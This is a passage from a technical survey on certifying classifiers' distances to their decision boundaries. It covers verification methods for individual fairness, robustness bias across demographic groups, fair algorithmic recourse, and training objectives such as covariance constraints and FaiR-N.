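Each neuron that can switch adds some error of this kind, so bounds get looser as the range grows. To tighten them, a verifier can split the range and bound each part separately, or write the network as a mixed-integer program. If an exact solver stops early, its current lower bound on the distance is still a valid certified radius. The hardness theorems limit how quickly any method can close the remaining gap in the worst case.

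### A bound on the error near the boundary

Brau and colleagues used a method that needs less computation, deriving upper and lower bounds from the gradient search described in an earlier section. Let t be the distance from a person to the boundary in the gradient's direction. The true distance to the boundary is at most t. They proved that if the score is smooth and the person is close enough to the boundary, the true distance is also more than t/ρ, where ρ is a number between √2 and 2 chosen in advance.

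At points near a smooth boundary, the gradient is nearly parallel to the shortest path to the boundary, and the nearby part of the boundary fits between two parallel planes. The proof combines these facts to limit how much longer the path along the gradient can be than the shortest path. A smaller ρ gives a tighter bound, but the bound applies in a narrower band around the boundary.

With ρ = 1.461, the band extends to at least 0.135 times the smallest gradient length divided by the largest second derivative near the boundary. For a linear score, the second derivative is zero and the bound holds everywhere. For a real network, these extremes are hard to calculate, so Brau and colleagues estimated the band's width from test images as the smallest measured distance at which the bound failed. The estimates were 0.59 for handwritten digits, 0.58 for traffic signs, 0.13 for CIFAR-10 and 0.08 for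 pictures of clothing.

Because the band's width is estimated, the result is also an estimate. The lower bound was too high for 0.12% to 0.54% of the images that were supposed to be inside the band, depending on the dataset. The true rates could be higher, because the bound was compared with distances found by searches, which can overestimate the true distance but not underestimate it.

The method needs one gradient and about 16 evaluations of the network per class. With a similar amount of computation, CLEVER, which estimates a local Lipschitz constant from sampled gradients, gave lower bounds that were too high for 32% to 67% of the images. This comparison put CLEVER at a disadvantage, because it used 20 gradients instead of the recommended 512,000. But a Lipschitz constant estimated from samples cannot prove a lower bound, because the steepest slope may lie between the samples.

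### Checking one person or every pair

All the methods for certifying a radius around a person can perform a local fairness check, which tests whether anyone similar to that person gets a different decision. A global check tests whether any two similar people get different decisions. A bank could pass a local check for every applicant in its files and still treat a future applicant unfairly, whereas a global proof would cover future applicants too.

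On a connected region, a hard classifier can pass a global fairness check at a positive similarity radius only if it gives everyone in the region the same decision. Verifiers therefore check narrower properties. Some count two people as similar only if they differ in a sensitive feature and nothing else. Others compare probabilities instead of decisions and allow a small difference, or report the share of possible people for whom they can prove fairness.

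John and colleagues described their 2020 work as the first to verify individual fairness globally. They call a verifier sound if every classifier it declares fair is fair, and complete if it always finishes and any violation it reports is real. Their verifier for linear classifiers is both sound and complete. Their verifiers for polynomial and radial basis function (RBF) models, which are more flexible, are sound but may fail to reach an answer.

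They tested 24 models on four datasets with 8 to 20 features, allowing only sensitive features such as race or sex to vary. The verifiers found a violation in ten models, proved ten fair and could not decide on four. Run times ranged from a tenth of a second to 78 minutes. In one violation, an income model predicted more than $50,000 for a 60-year-old married white man who worked eight hours a week, but less when his race changed to "Other".

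John and colleagues ran a random testing program with 50,000 samples on each of the six models for German credit data. It found no violations, although the verifiers had found violations in two of the models.

For half of the linear and RBF models, the researchers set the sensitive features to zero throughout the training data. All four linear models then passed, but two of the four RBF models still failed. A linear model can give no weight to a feature that never varies in training, but an RBF model's decision depends on how far each new applicant is from the training cases, so a nonzero value can still affect the decision.

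### Comparing pairs in a neural network

In *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022) extended global checks to neural networks. They bounded the largest difference δ between the acceptance probabilities of any two people within a similarity radius ε of each other. To compute the bound, they used a mixed-integer program that contains two copies of the network and has both people as unknowns.

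Such a bound also gives everyone a certified radius. If no two people within 0.2 of each other have probabilities more than 0.1 apart, anyone with a probability above 0.6 or below 0.4 is at least 0.2 from the boundary.

The program must approximate the curve that turns a logit into a probability, because the size of the difference in probabilities matters. An ordinary local check can stop at the logits, because their sign determines the decision. Benussi and colleagues enclose the curve between upper and lower chains of straight segments, which approach it as the number of segments grows.

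They also replace the set of similar pairs under a Mahalanobis metric with a box that contains it. The proof remains sound, but the box's corners are at distance √n·ε, where n is the number of features. With 25 features, the bound can therefore include pairs up to 5ε apart.

Benussi and colleagues applied the method to data on income, credit default, credit risk and crime. Their main tests covered networks with one to four layers of 8 to 64 neurons and limited the solver to 180 seconds. The networks did not use the sensitive features directly. At a radius of 0.25, the upper bound on δ exceeded 0.5 for every network. Benussi and colleagues took this to mean that similar people could be classified differently. A true difference above 0.5 would put their outputs on opposite sides of 0.5, but an upper bound above 0.5 does not prove that such a pair exists.

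Networks with more layers tended to have smaller bounds, the opposite of what researchers usually find when they test resistance to adversarial examples. Benussi and colleagues suggest that deeper networks may depend less on the exact value of any one feature.

Khedr and Shoukry (2023), in *CertiFair*, showed how to check the individual fairness of hard decisions with ordinary verification software. They combine two copies of the network into one that takes a pair of people as input and outputs 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they agree. The software then checks whether the output can exceed zero for any pair of similar people.

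To get more than a yes or no, they divided the possible people into groups with the same categorical features and reported the percentage of groups without a violation. They compared this global measure with local fairness on the Adult dataset, which contains census data on income. They trained a separate network for each similarity threshold, the amount by which each numerical feature may differ after scaling to between 0 and 1. The training method encouraged fairness around the people in the training data.

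| Threshold | Certified local fairness | Certified global fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 100% | 66% |
| 0.05 | 81% | 6% |
| 0.07 | 100% | 57% |
| 0.10 | 99.95% | 66% |

Local success did not guarantee global success. But the global measure is also very strict. If all the numerical features can vary, each group is a connected region, so a group passes only if everyone in it gets the same decision. A lender that approves people with high incomes and rejects people with low incomes would fail in every group where income changed the decision. The measure also gives each combination of categories equal weight, however few people belong to it.

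### Measuring the fair share of possible people

Kim and colleagues count two people as similar only if they are identical except for one protected feature, such as gender. Their program, FairQuant, takes a region of inputs and bounds the network's output separately for the two values of that feature. If both ranges are positive or both are negative, everyone in the region gets the same decision as their counterpart, so the region is fair. If one is positive and the other negative, every pair in the region is treated unfairly. Otherwise, the program splits the region and repeats the check on each part.

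The hiring example has 30 combinations of interview score and experience, and so 30 pairs of a woman and an otherwise identical man. The first bounds are −0.2 to 2.64 for women and −0.8 to 2.37 for men, which don't prove any pair fair or unfair. After a split by interview score, the program proves that all 12 pairs with scores of 4 or 5 are fair. Another split adds the six pairs with a score of 3, bringing the provably fair share to 60%. Working through the remaining 12 pairs by hand shows that six are unfair, because the woman gets an offer and the man does not.

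The researchers compared FairQuant with Fairify, an earlier program that uses exact logical solving, on 32 networks. Each program had up to 30 minutes per network. The table gives the lowest and highest share of possible people that each program proved are treated fairly, and the range of FairQuant's running times.

| Dataset and protected feature | Networks | Inputs | Fairify | FairQuant | FairQuant's time |
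|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, age | 8 | 16 | 1–77% | 84–96% | 0.4–71 s |
| German credit, age | 5 | 20 | 0–99% | 33–99.8% | 0.3–32 s |
| Adult income, gender | 12 | 13 | 0–0.6% | 19–91% | 0.9 s–8 min |
| COMPAS reoffending, race | 7 | 6 | 0–80% | 97–98% | 0.01–101 s |

FairQuant found unfair pairs in all 32 networks. The comparison of shares somewhat favours FairQuant, because Fairify was not designed to measure shares and stops examining a region once it finds a violation.

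The number of inputs can matter more than the size of the network. For the largest network, which had 10,000 hidden neurons but only six inputs about defendants, FairQuant decided every case in 101 seconds, proving 97.6% fair and 2.4% unfair. For an income network with 128 hidden neurons and 13 inputs, it took about four minutes and left 81% of the possible people undecided. Some of these are undecided because of the program's settings. Once FairQuant has split a region 15 times, it stops as soon as it finds one unfair pair there and counts the whole region as undecided.

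These percentages are shares of the space of possible inputs, with every combination of features counted as equally likely. The features in the German credit data have more than 435 trillion possible combinations, most of which match no real person. If real defendants were concentrated in the unfair 2.4% of the COMPAS space, far more than 2.4% of them could be treated unfairly. Kim and colleagues note that the method could weight regions by how many people they contain, but this requires a reliable model of the population.

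### Measuring the fair share of people

A local check on a sample avoids that problem because it counts real people. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) describe a verification toolbox that includes such a check, FairNNV. It follows a whole set of inputs through the network and reports the percentage of people for whom it can prove fairness. They ran it on two networks trained on the Adult data, a smaller one with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons and a larger one with a single hidden layer of 50. At radius 0 only the sensitive feature may change, and at larger radii the other features may change too.

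| Radius | Smaller network, proved fair | Time per person | Larger network, proved fair | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 0.8 s | 87% | 0.7 s |
| 0.02 | 84% | 1.1 s | 84% | 5.8 s |
| 0.05 | 69% | 2.2 s | 71% | 21.8 s |
| 0.07 | 50% | 3.4 s | 50% | 39.7 s |
| 0.10 | 22% | 5.5 s | 27% | 98.7 s |

Each column of percentages gives the distribution of certified radii among the people tested. In both networks, half of these people have a certified radius of at least 0.07, and only about a quarter reach 0.10. For more than a tenth, FairNNV could not prove fairness even when only the sensitive feature changed.

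The two networks have nearly the same distribution, but at a radius of 0.10 the larger one takes 18 times as long to check. A larger radius lets more neurons switch on or off, which creates more cases to check. At these speeds, checking 10,000 people one after another on the larger network would take about 16 hours at a radius of 0.02 and more than 11 days at 0.10.

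## Judging individuals and groups by their distances

An auditor often has two bounds on a person's distance from the decision boundary. A proof gives the lower bound, a certified radius, and a search gives the upper bound, the distance to somebody who receives a different decision. The person's decision is fair if the lower bound exceeds the similarity radius ε and unfair if the upper bound is at most ε. Otherwise, the bounds don't settle whether it is fair.

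Suppose the lower and upper bounds on one applicant's distance from the decision boundary are 0.2 and 0.7. The decision is then fair at ε = 0.1, unfair at ε = 0.8 and undecided at ε = 0.5. A first-order estimate of 0.6 would not settle the case at ε = 0.5, because such estimates can be too high. Both bounds must also be for the same classifier and metric, so a radius for a smoothed classifier cannot be combined with an upper bound found by searching on the original classifier.

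When an audit leaves some cases undecided, a group's share of unfair decisions is known only as a range. Suppose an audit shows that 10% of the decisions in each of two groups are unfair, but leaves 2% undecided in the first group and 20% in the second. The unfair share is then between 10% and 12% in the first group and between 10% and 30% in the second. An auditor who counted undecided cases as fair would report 10% for both groups.

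Many audits compare each person's decision with those for the k most similar people in the dataset, rather than using boundary distances. Binita Maity (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits*, points out that the result can change even if the model doesn't, because small errors in the recorded features can change who the nearest neighbours are. With five neighbours and yes-or-no decisions, replacing one neighbour can change the share who got the same decision by 20 percentage points. If the errors move each person by at most e, the distance between any two people changes by at most 2e. The neighbours therefore stay the same if the nearest non-neighbour is more than 4e farther away than the farthest neighbour.

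Such errors are easier to account for with a certified radius. An error of 0.05 in the applicant's features can reduce the radius from 0.2 to 0.15 at worst, so the decision is still fair at ε = 0.1.

### What the distance means to accepted and rejected people

Ana and Ben are both 0.2 from the bank's decision boundary. Ben has a loan, and this distance keeps small recording errors from changing that decision. Ana would have to change by the same distance to get a loan.

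A rejected person who is farther from the decision boundary does better on the fairness test but has harder recourse. An applicant with a score of −4 passes the test at any radius below 4, because nobody that similar gets a loan, but has much farther to go to be approved than Ana, who fails the test at a radius of 0.3. If the bank moved its boundary away from everyone it rejects, their results on the fairness test would improve, but their recourse would get harder.

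Gupta and colleagues defend recourse on the grounds of agency. They argue that people should be able to do something about a decision that harms them, which they can't if the decision is based only on features they can't change. In their view, recourse is a separate matter from whether the original decision was fair. They also reject the objection that equalising recourse lowers the standard for disadvantaged groups, because that objection assumes the original standard was right.

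In an example from *FaiR-N*, by Sharma and colleagues, a lender turns down a woman and a man with similar features. She would need $10,000 more income to get the loan, and he would need $5,000 more. Comparing only the decisions would miss this difference, because both were rejected. Sharma and colleagues note that the distance metric should reflect how hard each change is, so that equal distances mean equally hard changes.

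### Robustness bias

*Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) compares groups without separating accepted people from rejected ones. It defines a classifier as having robustness bias on a dataset if the members of some group are significantly closer to or farther from the decision boundary than everyone else. The groups can be based on race, gender or the correct class.

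One example compares two classifiers that both label every point correctly. Under the first classifier, 70% of group A and 30% of group B are within a given distance of the decision boundary. Under the second, 30% of each group is within that distance. The classifiers have identical accuracy and error rates, but under the first, an attacker who can change inputs by that distance would succeed far more often against group A than against group B.

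For every distance τ, they plot the share of a group's members who are correctly classified and farther than τ from the boundary. The area under this curve is the group's average distance, with misclassified members counted as zero. Their measure σ is the relative difference between this area and the area for the other groups. If a group's average is 0.3 and the average for the others is 0.4, σ is (0.3 − 0.4)/0.4 = −0.25. A negative value means the group is closer to the boundary on average.

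σ depends on accuracy as well as distance because misclassified members count as zero. Suppose every correctly classified member of two groups is at distance 1 from the boundary, but the classifier correctly classifies 70% of the first group and 50% of the second. The averages are then 0.7 and 0.5, and σ for the second group is about −0.29, although its correctly classified members are just as far from the boundary. Nanda and colleagues also define a comparison that includes only correct decisions, which avoids this problem but gives a separate result for every τ.

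Robustness bias also does not depend on which side of the boundary people are on. Suppose a bank correctly accepted everyone in one group, all with scores of 2, and correctly rejected everyone in another, all with scores of −2. The bank would show no robustness bias.

### Nanda and colleagues' audit

The audit covered five image classification tasks. Two required the classifier to predict people's age groups from photographs of their faces, using the Adience and UTKFace datasets. Nanda and colleagues call this task inherently flawed and used it only for illustration. The other three used small photographs from CIFAR-10, from CIFAR-100 with its original 100 classes, and from CIFAR-100 with those classes merged into 20 superclasses.

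For each task, they trained AlexNet, VGG19, ResNet50, DenseNet121 and SqueezeNet, five common deep networks that had been pretrained on ImageNet. They also trained some networks from scratch for particular datasets.

The paper uses class, race and gender to define 151 groups, which it calls partitions, and compares each with the rest of the data. Of these groups, 130 are CIFAR classes, so most of the comparisons concern animals and objects rather than people.

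For each partition, the researchers checked whether different methods gave σ the same sign, meaning that they agreed on whether the group was closer to the boundary or farther away:

- DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's search each agreed with exact distances in 125 of 151 cases, or 83%.
- Randomised smoothing agreed with exact distances in 101 of 151 cases, or 66.9%.
- The two searches agreed with each other in 708 of 755 cases, or 94%, across the five deep networks.

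Nobody could compute exact distances for the deep networks, so the exact distances came from a multinomial logistic regression, which computes a linear score for each class. The 83% agreement therefore does not show how accurate the searches are on deep networks. If the searches ran on the same regression, 83% is also surprisingly low. With linear scores, DeepFool's first step already leads to the nearest boundary point, so nearly all the signs should match. Nanda and colleagues take the 83% as support for the searches and don't explain the 26 disagreements.

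The 94% does concern deep networks, but two searches can agree because they make the same mistakes. Agreement in sign is also a modest requirement, because σ is a ratio and would stay the same if a search overestimated every distance fivefold. The sign becomes unreliable only if the search overestimates distances more for some groups than for others.

The table gives the accuracy of the five deep networks, the median exact distance under the logistic regression, and how often smoothing and each search agreed in sign on the deep networks.

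| Task | Accuracy | Median exact distance | Smoothing and DeepFool | Smoothing and Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77–92% | 0.40 | 75% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40–71% | 0.10 | 54% | 54% |
| CIFAR-100, superclasses | 55–81% | 0.06 | 66% | 67% |
| Adience | 46–51% | 0.38 | 83% | 80% |
| UTKFace | 68–71% | 0.12 | 74% | 73% |

If positive and negative signs are equally common, two unrelated methods would agree about half the time, so 54% is close to chance. Nanda and colleagues warn against relying much on these comparisons, because a search measures distances for the trained network, while smoothing changes the network before measuring them. They see no fully appropriate way to compare the two methods, though both found robustness bias.

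The results by race on UTKFace were more consistent. In all the networks, Black people's faces were closer to the boundary and Asian people's faces were farther from it, both under smoothing and mostly under the searches. In one example, a Euclidean change of 0.5 altered the predicted age group for a Black woman's photograph but not for a white man's. The logistic regression also showed a bias for Black people but none for women. People aged 40 to 60 were closer to the boundary in every network and children under 15 were farther away, while the results for people aged 15 to 25 and over 60 varied by network.

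Nanda and colleagues conclude that robustness bias depends partly on the data and partly on the model. After one pass through the training data, more than 80% of the biases already had the same sign as in the finished network. On UTKFace, the networks pretrained on ImageNet showed biases at that stage, while the one trained from scratch showed almost none. The comparison is uneven because the predictions of a network trained from scratch are still close to chance after one pass.

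These distances measure changes in pixel values, so they show whose photographs the classifier is most likely to get wrong after a little noise or a deliberate attack. They do not show whether similar people get similar predictions.

Being close to the boundary can also put a group at risk of losing accuracy when the model changes. In *Disparate Impact on Group Accuracy of Linearization for Private Inference*, Das, Romanelli and Fioretto (2024) studied networks in which engineers replace some ReLUs with linear functions to speed up calculations on encrypted data. In a small example, replacing half of the ReLUs lowered overall accuracy only from 99.3% to 99.0%, but accuracy for the minority fell from 93% to 88%. They link larger losses to groups near the boundary, although they judge nearness from the network's scores instead of measuring distances.

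### Equal recourse among the rejected

Gupta and colleagues define recourse as equal if the rejected members of two groups have the same average distance to the decision boundary. Sharma and colleagues give the same definition in words, but their training objective assigns accepted people a distance of zero and averages over the whole group, which can change whether two groups count as having equal recourse.

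Suppose two groups have 1,000 members each. The bank rejects 100 people in one group and 500 in the other. In both groups, the rejected people are an average distance of 2 from acceptance, so recourse is equal by Gupta and colleagues' definition. But averaged over all 1,000 members, with accepted members counted as 0, the distance is 0.2 in the first group and 1.0 in the second. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) objects to the usual definition for this reason. It proposes multiplying the average cost for rejected people by the rejection rate, which gives the average over the whole group.

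The average distance among rejected people can improve when a lender treats people worse. Suppose a bank rejects ten members of a group, each at distance 2 from acceptance. It then adds a condition that ten accepted members narrowly fail, each by 0.1. The average among rejected people falls from 2 to 1.05, although ten people have lost their loans and nobody has gained one. The average over the whole group rises, because the total distance goes from 20 to 21.

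Barrainkua and colleagues also use a measure called social burden, which counts only people who deserved acceptance, such as applicants who would have repaid. It is the average cost of recourse for the qualified people whom the classifier rejects, multiplied by the share of qualified people it rejects. Suppose each group of 1,000 has 400 qualified members, and the bank rejects 20 of them in one group and 100 in the other, each at a distance of 1 from acceptance. The social burdens are then 0.05 and 0.25. Calculating them requires knowing who would have repaid, which a lender rarely learns about people it rejects.

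The gap between groups can also be small when results are poor for everyone. In one of Barrainkua and colleagues' tests on the Adult census data, a standard correction meant to equalise the shares of male and female high earners that the classifier identified did so by lowering both shares to zero. The social burden of the worse-off group rose from 4.7 to 24.5 on average, though this varied widely between runs. Barrainkua and colleagues recommend reporting the burden of the worst-off group as well as the gap.

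Other criteria concern the advice that rejected people receive. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) proposes that a set of suggested actions should work for similar proportions of each group, and that each group should have the same number of workable actions to choose from. But according to *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), work on group fairness in recourse still focuses heavily on differences in cost.

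### Recourse when one change causes another

Boundary distance treats features as if people could change each one separately. In practice, a higher income usually leads to higher savings. If Ana's savings stayed the same, she would need about $3,300 more income to reach the bank's line. If every extra dollar of income eventually added 75 cents to her savings, about $1,700 would be enough. Someone with the same income and savings who spent all their extra income on rent would still need $3,300. The two people are the same distance from the boundary, but one needs about twice as much extra income to reach it.

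von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, account for this with a structural causal model. The model is a set of equations that calculates each feature from its causes and from unobserved background factors. The cost of recourse is then the cost of the cheapest set of deliberate changes that leads to acceptance once their effects on other features have followed. Recourse is fair at group level if the average cost for rejected people is the same in every group.

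Fairness of recourse can also be defined for individuals. Each person has a counterfactual twin, with the same background factors but a different race, sex or other protected attribute. A causal model calculates the twin's other features. Recourse is individually fair if it would take each person the same effort as it would take their twin.

Fair decisions do not guarantee fair recourse. In one example, a lender approves everyone with an above-average income, and this rule perfectly predicts who should get a credit card. Two groups have the same average income, but the standard deviation is 1 in the first group and 2 in the second. The lender approves half of each group. Belonging to the other group would not change anyone's decision, because it would only double or halve the person's distance from the average. Yet rejected people are on average 0.8 from approval in the first group and 1.6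 in the second.

Changing the classifier would not solve this problem, because recourse would be perfectly equal only if the classifier approved everyone or rejected everyone. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest changing people's circumstances instead. In the example, the state could pay a subsidy of 1.5 to everyone in the more varied group whose income is more than 1.5 below average. This would not change any decision, but it would lower that group's average distance from 1.6 to about 0.9.

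### Why equal averages do not make individuals equal

Another example from von Kügelgen and colleagues shows how unfair treatment of individuals can cancel out. A fair coin determines each person's group, and a second coin sets a background factor to 0 or 1. Each person has one feature, which equals the background factor in one group and one minus that factor in the other. The classifier accepts everyone whose feature is 1.

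If a classifier accepts half of each group and all the rejected people are equally far from its decision boundary, recourse is equal at group level. But each person's twin in the other group could still get the opposite decision. Group membership would then help half the people and harm the other half by the same amount, so the effects would cancel out in the group averages.

This example is unfair under the causal definition but not under every definition of individual fairness. The classifier always treats people with the same feature alike. A similarity metric based only on that feature would put each person as far as possible from their twin, and so allow the classifier to treat them differently. Whether the example is unfair therefore depends on whether people should be compared by the feature or by the background factor.

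Even without a causal model, equal average distances do not guarantee individual fairness. Suppose everyone in one group is at distance 1 from the boundary, while in another group half the people are at 0.1 and half are at 1.9. Both averages are 1, but at a similarity radius of 0.5, everyone in the first group passes the fairness test and half of the second group fails. If the two groups had the same distribution of distances, the same share of each would fail, but that share could still be above zero. Individual fairness does not guarantee equal averages either. If everyone in one group were at distance 1 and everyone in the other were at distance 5, all of them would pass at a radius of 0.5.

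Von Kügelgen and colleagues found the same mismatch in simulations with three features. Training a classifier with Gupta and colleagues' method reduced the gap in average distance from 0.96 to 0.04, measured in units of the classifier's margin, but the largest difference in cost between a person and their twin fell only from 1.63 to 1.36.

They then examined a classifier that predicted income from the Adult data without using sex, age or nationality. They divided people into eight groups by these three attributes and sampled ten rejected people from each. The largest gap between groups in average distance was 0.89, between older American men and older women from other countries. The largest gap in cost was 33.3, between older American women and older women from other countries. The average difference between people and their twins was 24.3, and the largest was 61.5.

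That largest difference was for an older woman from outside the United States, a high-school graduate who worked 25 hours a week. The lowest-cost recourse the method found for her was to work 92 hours a week, at a cost of 67. For her twin, an older American man, it was to attend professional school and work in the private sector, at a cost of 5.5. Her cost is the number of extra hours, so each additional weekly hour counts as one unit, while several further levels of education add only a few units. A different scale could change which person appeared to have the harder recourse. The results also depend on the assumed causal model, which determines each twin's characteristics.

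### Audits for a changing population

A group comparison may give a different result on a different sample of people. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, repeatedly drew 1,000 people from each of eight datasets. Common measures of group fairness varied widely between samples, even when the classifier stayed the same.

Small changes in people's features can also widen the gap between groups' predicted outcomes. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, altered six numerical features in the Adult data by up to 0.3 standard deviations each, choosing the changes to cause errors. The gap between the shares of men and women whom ordinary classifiers predicted to be high earners grew from about 19 to 24 percentage points.

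Ehyaei and colleagues calculate the largest gap that any population close to the observed one could produce. They measure closeness by Wasserstein distance, a family of measures that includes the earthmover distance described in the first section. They let people's features change but keep each person's group and correct outcome fixed.

In the simplest version, each person may move by at most δ. Group A's acceptance rate rises most relative to group B's if every rejected member of A within δ of the boundary becomes accepted and every accepted member of B within δ becomes rejected. Suppose a bank accepts 50% of A and 45% of B. If 6% of A are rejected and within δ of the boundary, and 4% of B are accepted and within δ of it, the gap can grow from 5 to 15 percentage points. The auditor must also check the opposite shift, which could put B ahead.

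Apart from ties at exactly δ, the share of people within δ of the boundary equals the share who fail the individual fairness test at radius δ. A group's gap can therefore be fragile because its members are close to the boundary, which is also why they fail the test.

Ehyaei and colleagues also give a simpler, more cautious bound. It divides the share of the whole population within δ of the boundary by the smaller group's share of the population, and adds the result to the observed gap. If 2% of people are within δ, this adds 4 points when the groups are equal in size and 40 points when the minority makes up 5% of the population. Ehyaei and colleagues conclude that small minorities make the guarantee much harder to achieve. But the exact formula uses only the shares within each group, so a minority's size has no effect of its own.

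Group size does matter in another version, which limits the average movement rather than each person's. Suppose 10 of 100 people belong to a minority and the average movement can be at most 0.01. The total movement can then be at most 1, which is enough to move five rejected people across the boundary if each is 0.2 away from it. This raises their group's acceptance rate by 50 percentage points if all five belong to the minority, but by less than 6 if all five belong to the majority.

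Ehyaei and colleagues' algorithm, DRUNE, finds the worst case in this version by first measuring everyone's distance from the boundary. It then moves the people who change the gap most per unit of movement, until it reaches the limit. The second step is fast, and they identify measuring the distances as the main difficulty. They use a form of Newton's method, which can settle on a boundary point that isn't the nearest. The measured distance is then too long, and the calculated worst case may be too small. An auditor who needs a guarantee could instead use certified radii, which are never longer than the true distances and so can overstate the worst case but not understate it.

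Ehyaei and colleagues tested the method on applications for home equity loans. They trained 10,000 classifiers on samples of 1,000 applicants and limited movement to 0.01. The worst case calculated from a sample was usually larger than the gap in the full dataset, as their theory predicts for large enough samples.

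## Training classifiers to change the distances

A lender that finds unequal distances in an audit can train a new classifier with those distances in the objective. Most such methods equalise averages over groups, which can still leave individuals at unequal distances. A few methods target individual fairness and define similarity narrowly, because in a connected region only a constant classifier keeps the boundary away from everyone.

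### Covariance with signed distance

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, wanted linear classifiers to accept similar shares of each group. An acceptance rate jumps whenever the boundary passes a person and stays flat in between, so it gives an optimiser no useful gradient. They therefore constrained the covariance between the sensitive attribute z and the signed distance from the boundary:

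|(1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)(w·xᵢ + b)| ≤ c

Here N is the number of people, z̄ is the average of z, and c is a limit that the designer sets. The sum is linear in the weights, so the constraint is convex. Standard software can still reliably find the best solution when this constraint is added to logistic regression.

If z is 1 for a share q of the people and 0 for the rest, the covariance is q(1 − q) times the difference between the two groups' average signed distances. Setting c to zero therefore makes these averages equal, but the acceptance rates can still differ. Suppose half of one group is at +1 and half at −1, while 90% of the other group is at +0.1 and 10% at −0.9. Both averages are zero, but the classifier accepts 50% of the first group and 90% of the second.

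The score w·x + b equals the signed distance only if w has length one. When c is above zero, halving all the weights halves the covariance without moving the boundary. The training loss discourages this, because smaller weights also make correct predictions less confident.

### Equalising the distances of rejected people

Signed distances also allow accepted people to offset rejected ones, so a group can have a good average although its rejected members are very far from acceptance. Gupta and colleagues constrain only the distances of rejected people. They start from a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest empty margin on either side and charges a penalty for people inside the margin or on the wrong side. Their version minimises

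½‖w‖² + ν·(total margin violations) + λ·E

subject to −E ≤ u ≤ E, where u is the difference between the two groups' average recourse. The constants ν and λ set the price of violations and of unequal recourse.

Calculating u requires knowing who is rejected, which depends on the classifier being trained. Gupta and colleagues therefore train an ordinary support vector machine first, use its rejections to calculate u, and train again. They repeat this for ten rounds in their experiments. Their definition of recourse averages over a group's rejected members only, but their formula for u divides each group's total by the size of the whole group, so u also depends on the group's rejection rate.

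The method also works with kernels, which give a support vector machine curved boundaries by adding combinations of features, such as squares and products. The method then measures distance in the enlarged set of features, and that distance can differ greatly from the change a person would have to make. For the earlier classifier with gap x² − 1, a person at x = 3 is 2 from the boundary. If x² is a separate feature, the same person is 8 from the boundary, because the calculation changes x² from 9 to 1 while keeping x at 3.

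On four datasets about credit and reoffending, the constraint reduced the average recourse gap in the training data by 52% to 90% with a linear boundary and by 51% to 100% with polynomial kernels. The reductions were much smaller on new people, 0% to 29% and 23% to 55% respectively. Accuracy fell by at most about 1%. Three of the datasets were samples of only 1,000 people, with 200 used for testing, so the test averages were calculated from few rejected people.

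For black-box classifiers, Gupta and colleagues change the training data's weights instead of the objective. They estimate distances with LIME, as described earlier, and give each rejected person the weight

(smallest distance among rejected people) / (this person's distance)

Accepted people keep a weight of 1. If the nearest rejected person is 0.1 from the boundary, a rejected person at a distance of 2 gets a weight of 0.05. Retraining then puts less emphasis on classifying distant rejected people correctly, which lets the boundary move towards them. The weights don't depend on group membership, so they narrow the gap between groups only if the disadvantaged group has more of the distant people.

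Reweighting reduced the test gap by 14% to 100% for logistic regression, random forests and AdaBoost, which, like random forests, combines many simple classifiers. Accuracy fell more than it did for support vector machines, by around 7% in some cases. For logistic regression on data about financial distress, the gap fell by 20% in training and 100% in testing. Chance probably explains some of the large test reductions, because a method that worked consistently would be unlikely to do so much better on people outside the training data.

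### FaiR-N's combined objective

FaiR-N, the training method of Sharma and colleagues, tries to equalise recourse and make the network more robust at the same time. Its objective is

cross-entropy + λ_F·|D_a − D_b| + λ_R / D

Cross-entropy rewards accurate predictions. D_a and D_b are the two groups' average distances, counting accepted people as zero. D is everyone's average distance, including accepted people, so the last term shrinks as people move away from the boundary. All the distances are logit gaps, not divided by the gradient.

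If λ_F is too large, the network can make the middle term zero by accepting everyone. Sharma and colleagues saw accuracy fall for this reason, and also when λ_R was too large. The terms can also conflict. Most people in the Adult data are low earners, so moving the boundary closer to rejected women reduces the average distance.

They report a fairness index, e^(−|D_a − D_b|), which is 1 when the averages are equal, and a robustness index, which is D. The table gives averages over five runs of small networks. The groups are men and women in Adult, people above and below 25 in the German credit data, and white and non-white patients in MEPS, an American survey of medical spending.

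| Measure | Adult, ordinary | Adult, FaiR-N | German, ordinary | German, FaiR-N | MEPS, ordinary | MEPS, FaiR-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.821 | 0.808 | 0.767 | 0.750 | 0.848 | 0.838 |
| Fairness index | 0.502 | 0.968 | 0.941 | 0.946 | 0.726 | 0.954 |
| Robustness index | 2.16 | 2.52 | 1.43 | 1.90 | 2.24 | 3.25 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 0.399 | 0.050 | 0.120 | 0.053 | 0.104 | 0.035 |
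| Gap in false positive rates | 0.105 | 0.017 | 0.215 | 0.082 | 0.023 | 0.010 |

The true positive rate is the share of people with a positive correct outcome, such as actual high earners, whom the network classifies as positive. The false positive rate is the share of people with a negative correct outcome whom it classifies as positive.

Rescaling a network's logits can change both indices without moving the boundary or changing any decisions. In the network with a fairness index of 0.502, the groups' average logit gaps differ by 0.69. Dividing all its logits by 20 would reduce that difference to 0.034 and raise the index to 0.966, about the same as FaiR-N's. Multiplying them by 1.17 would raise the robustness index from 2.16 to 2.53.

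Uniform rescaling alone cannot explain the Adult results, because it moves the two indices in opposite directions. But a network could improve both indices by making its score flatter among rejected people and steeper among accepted ones. The gaps in true and false positive rates are more informative because they depend only on decisions, and their large fall shows that FaiR-N moved the boundary.

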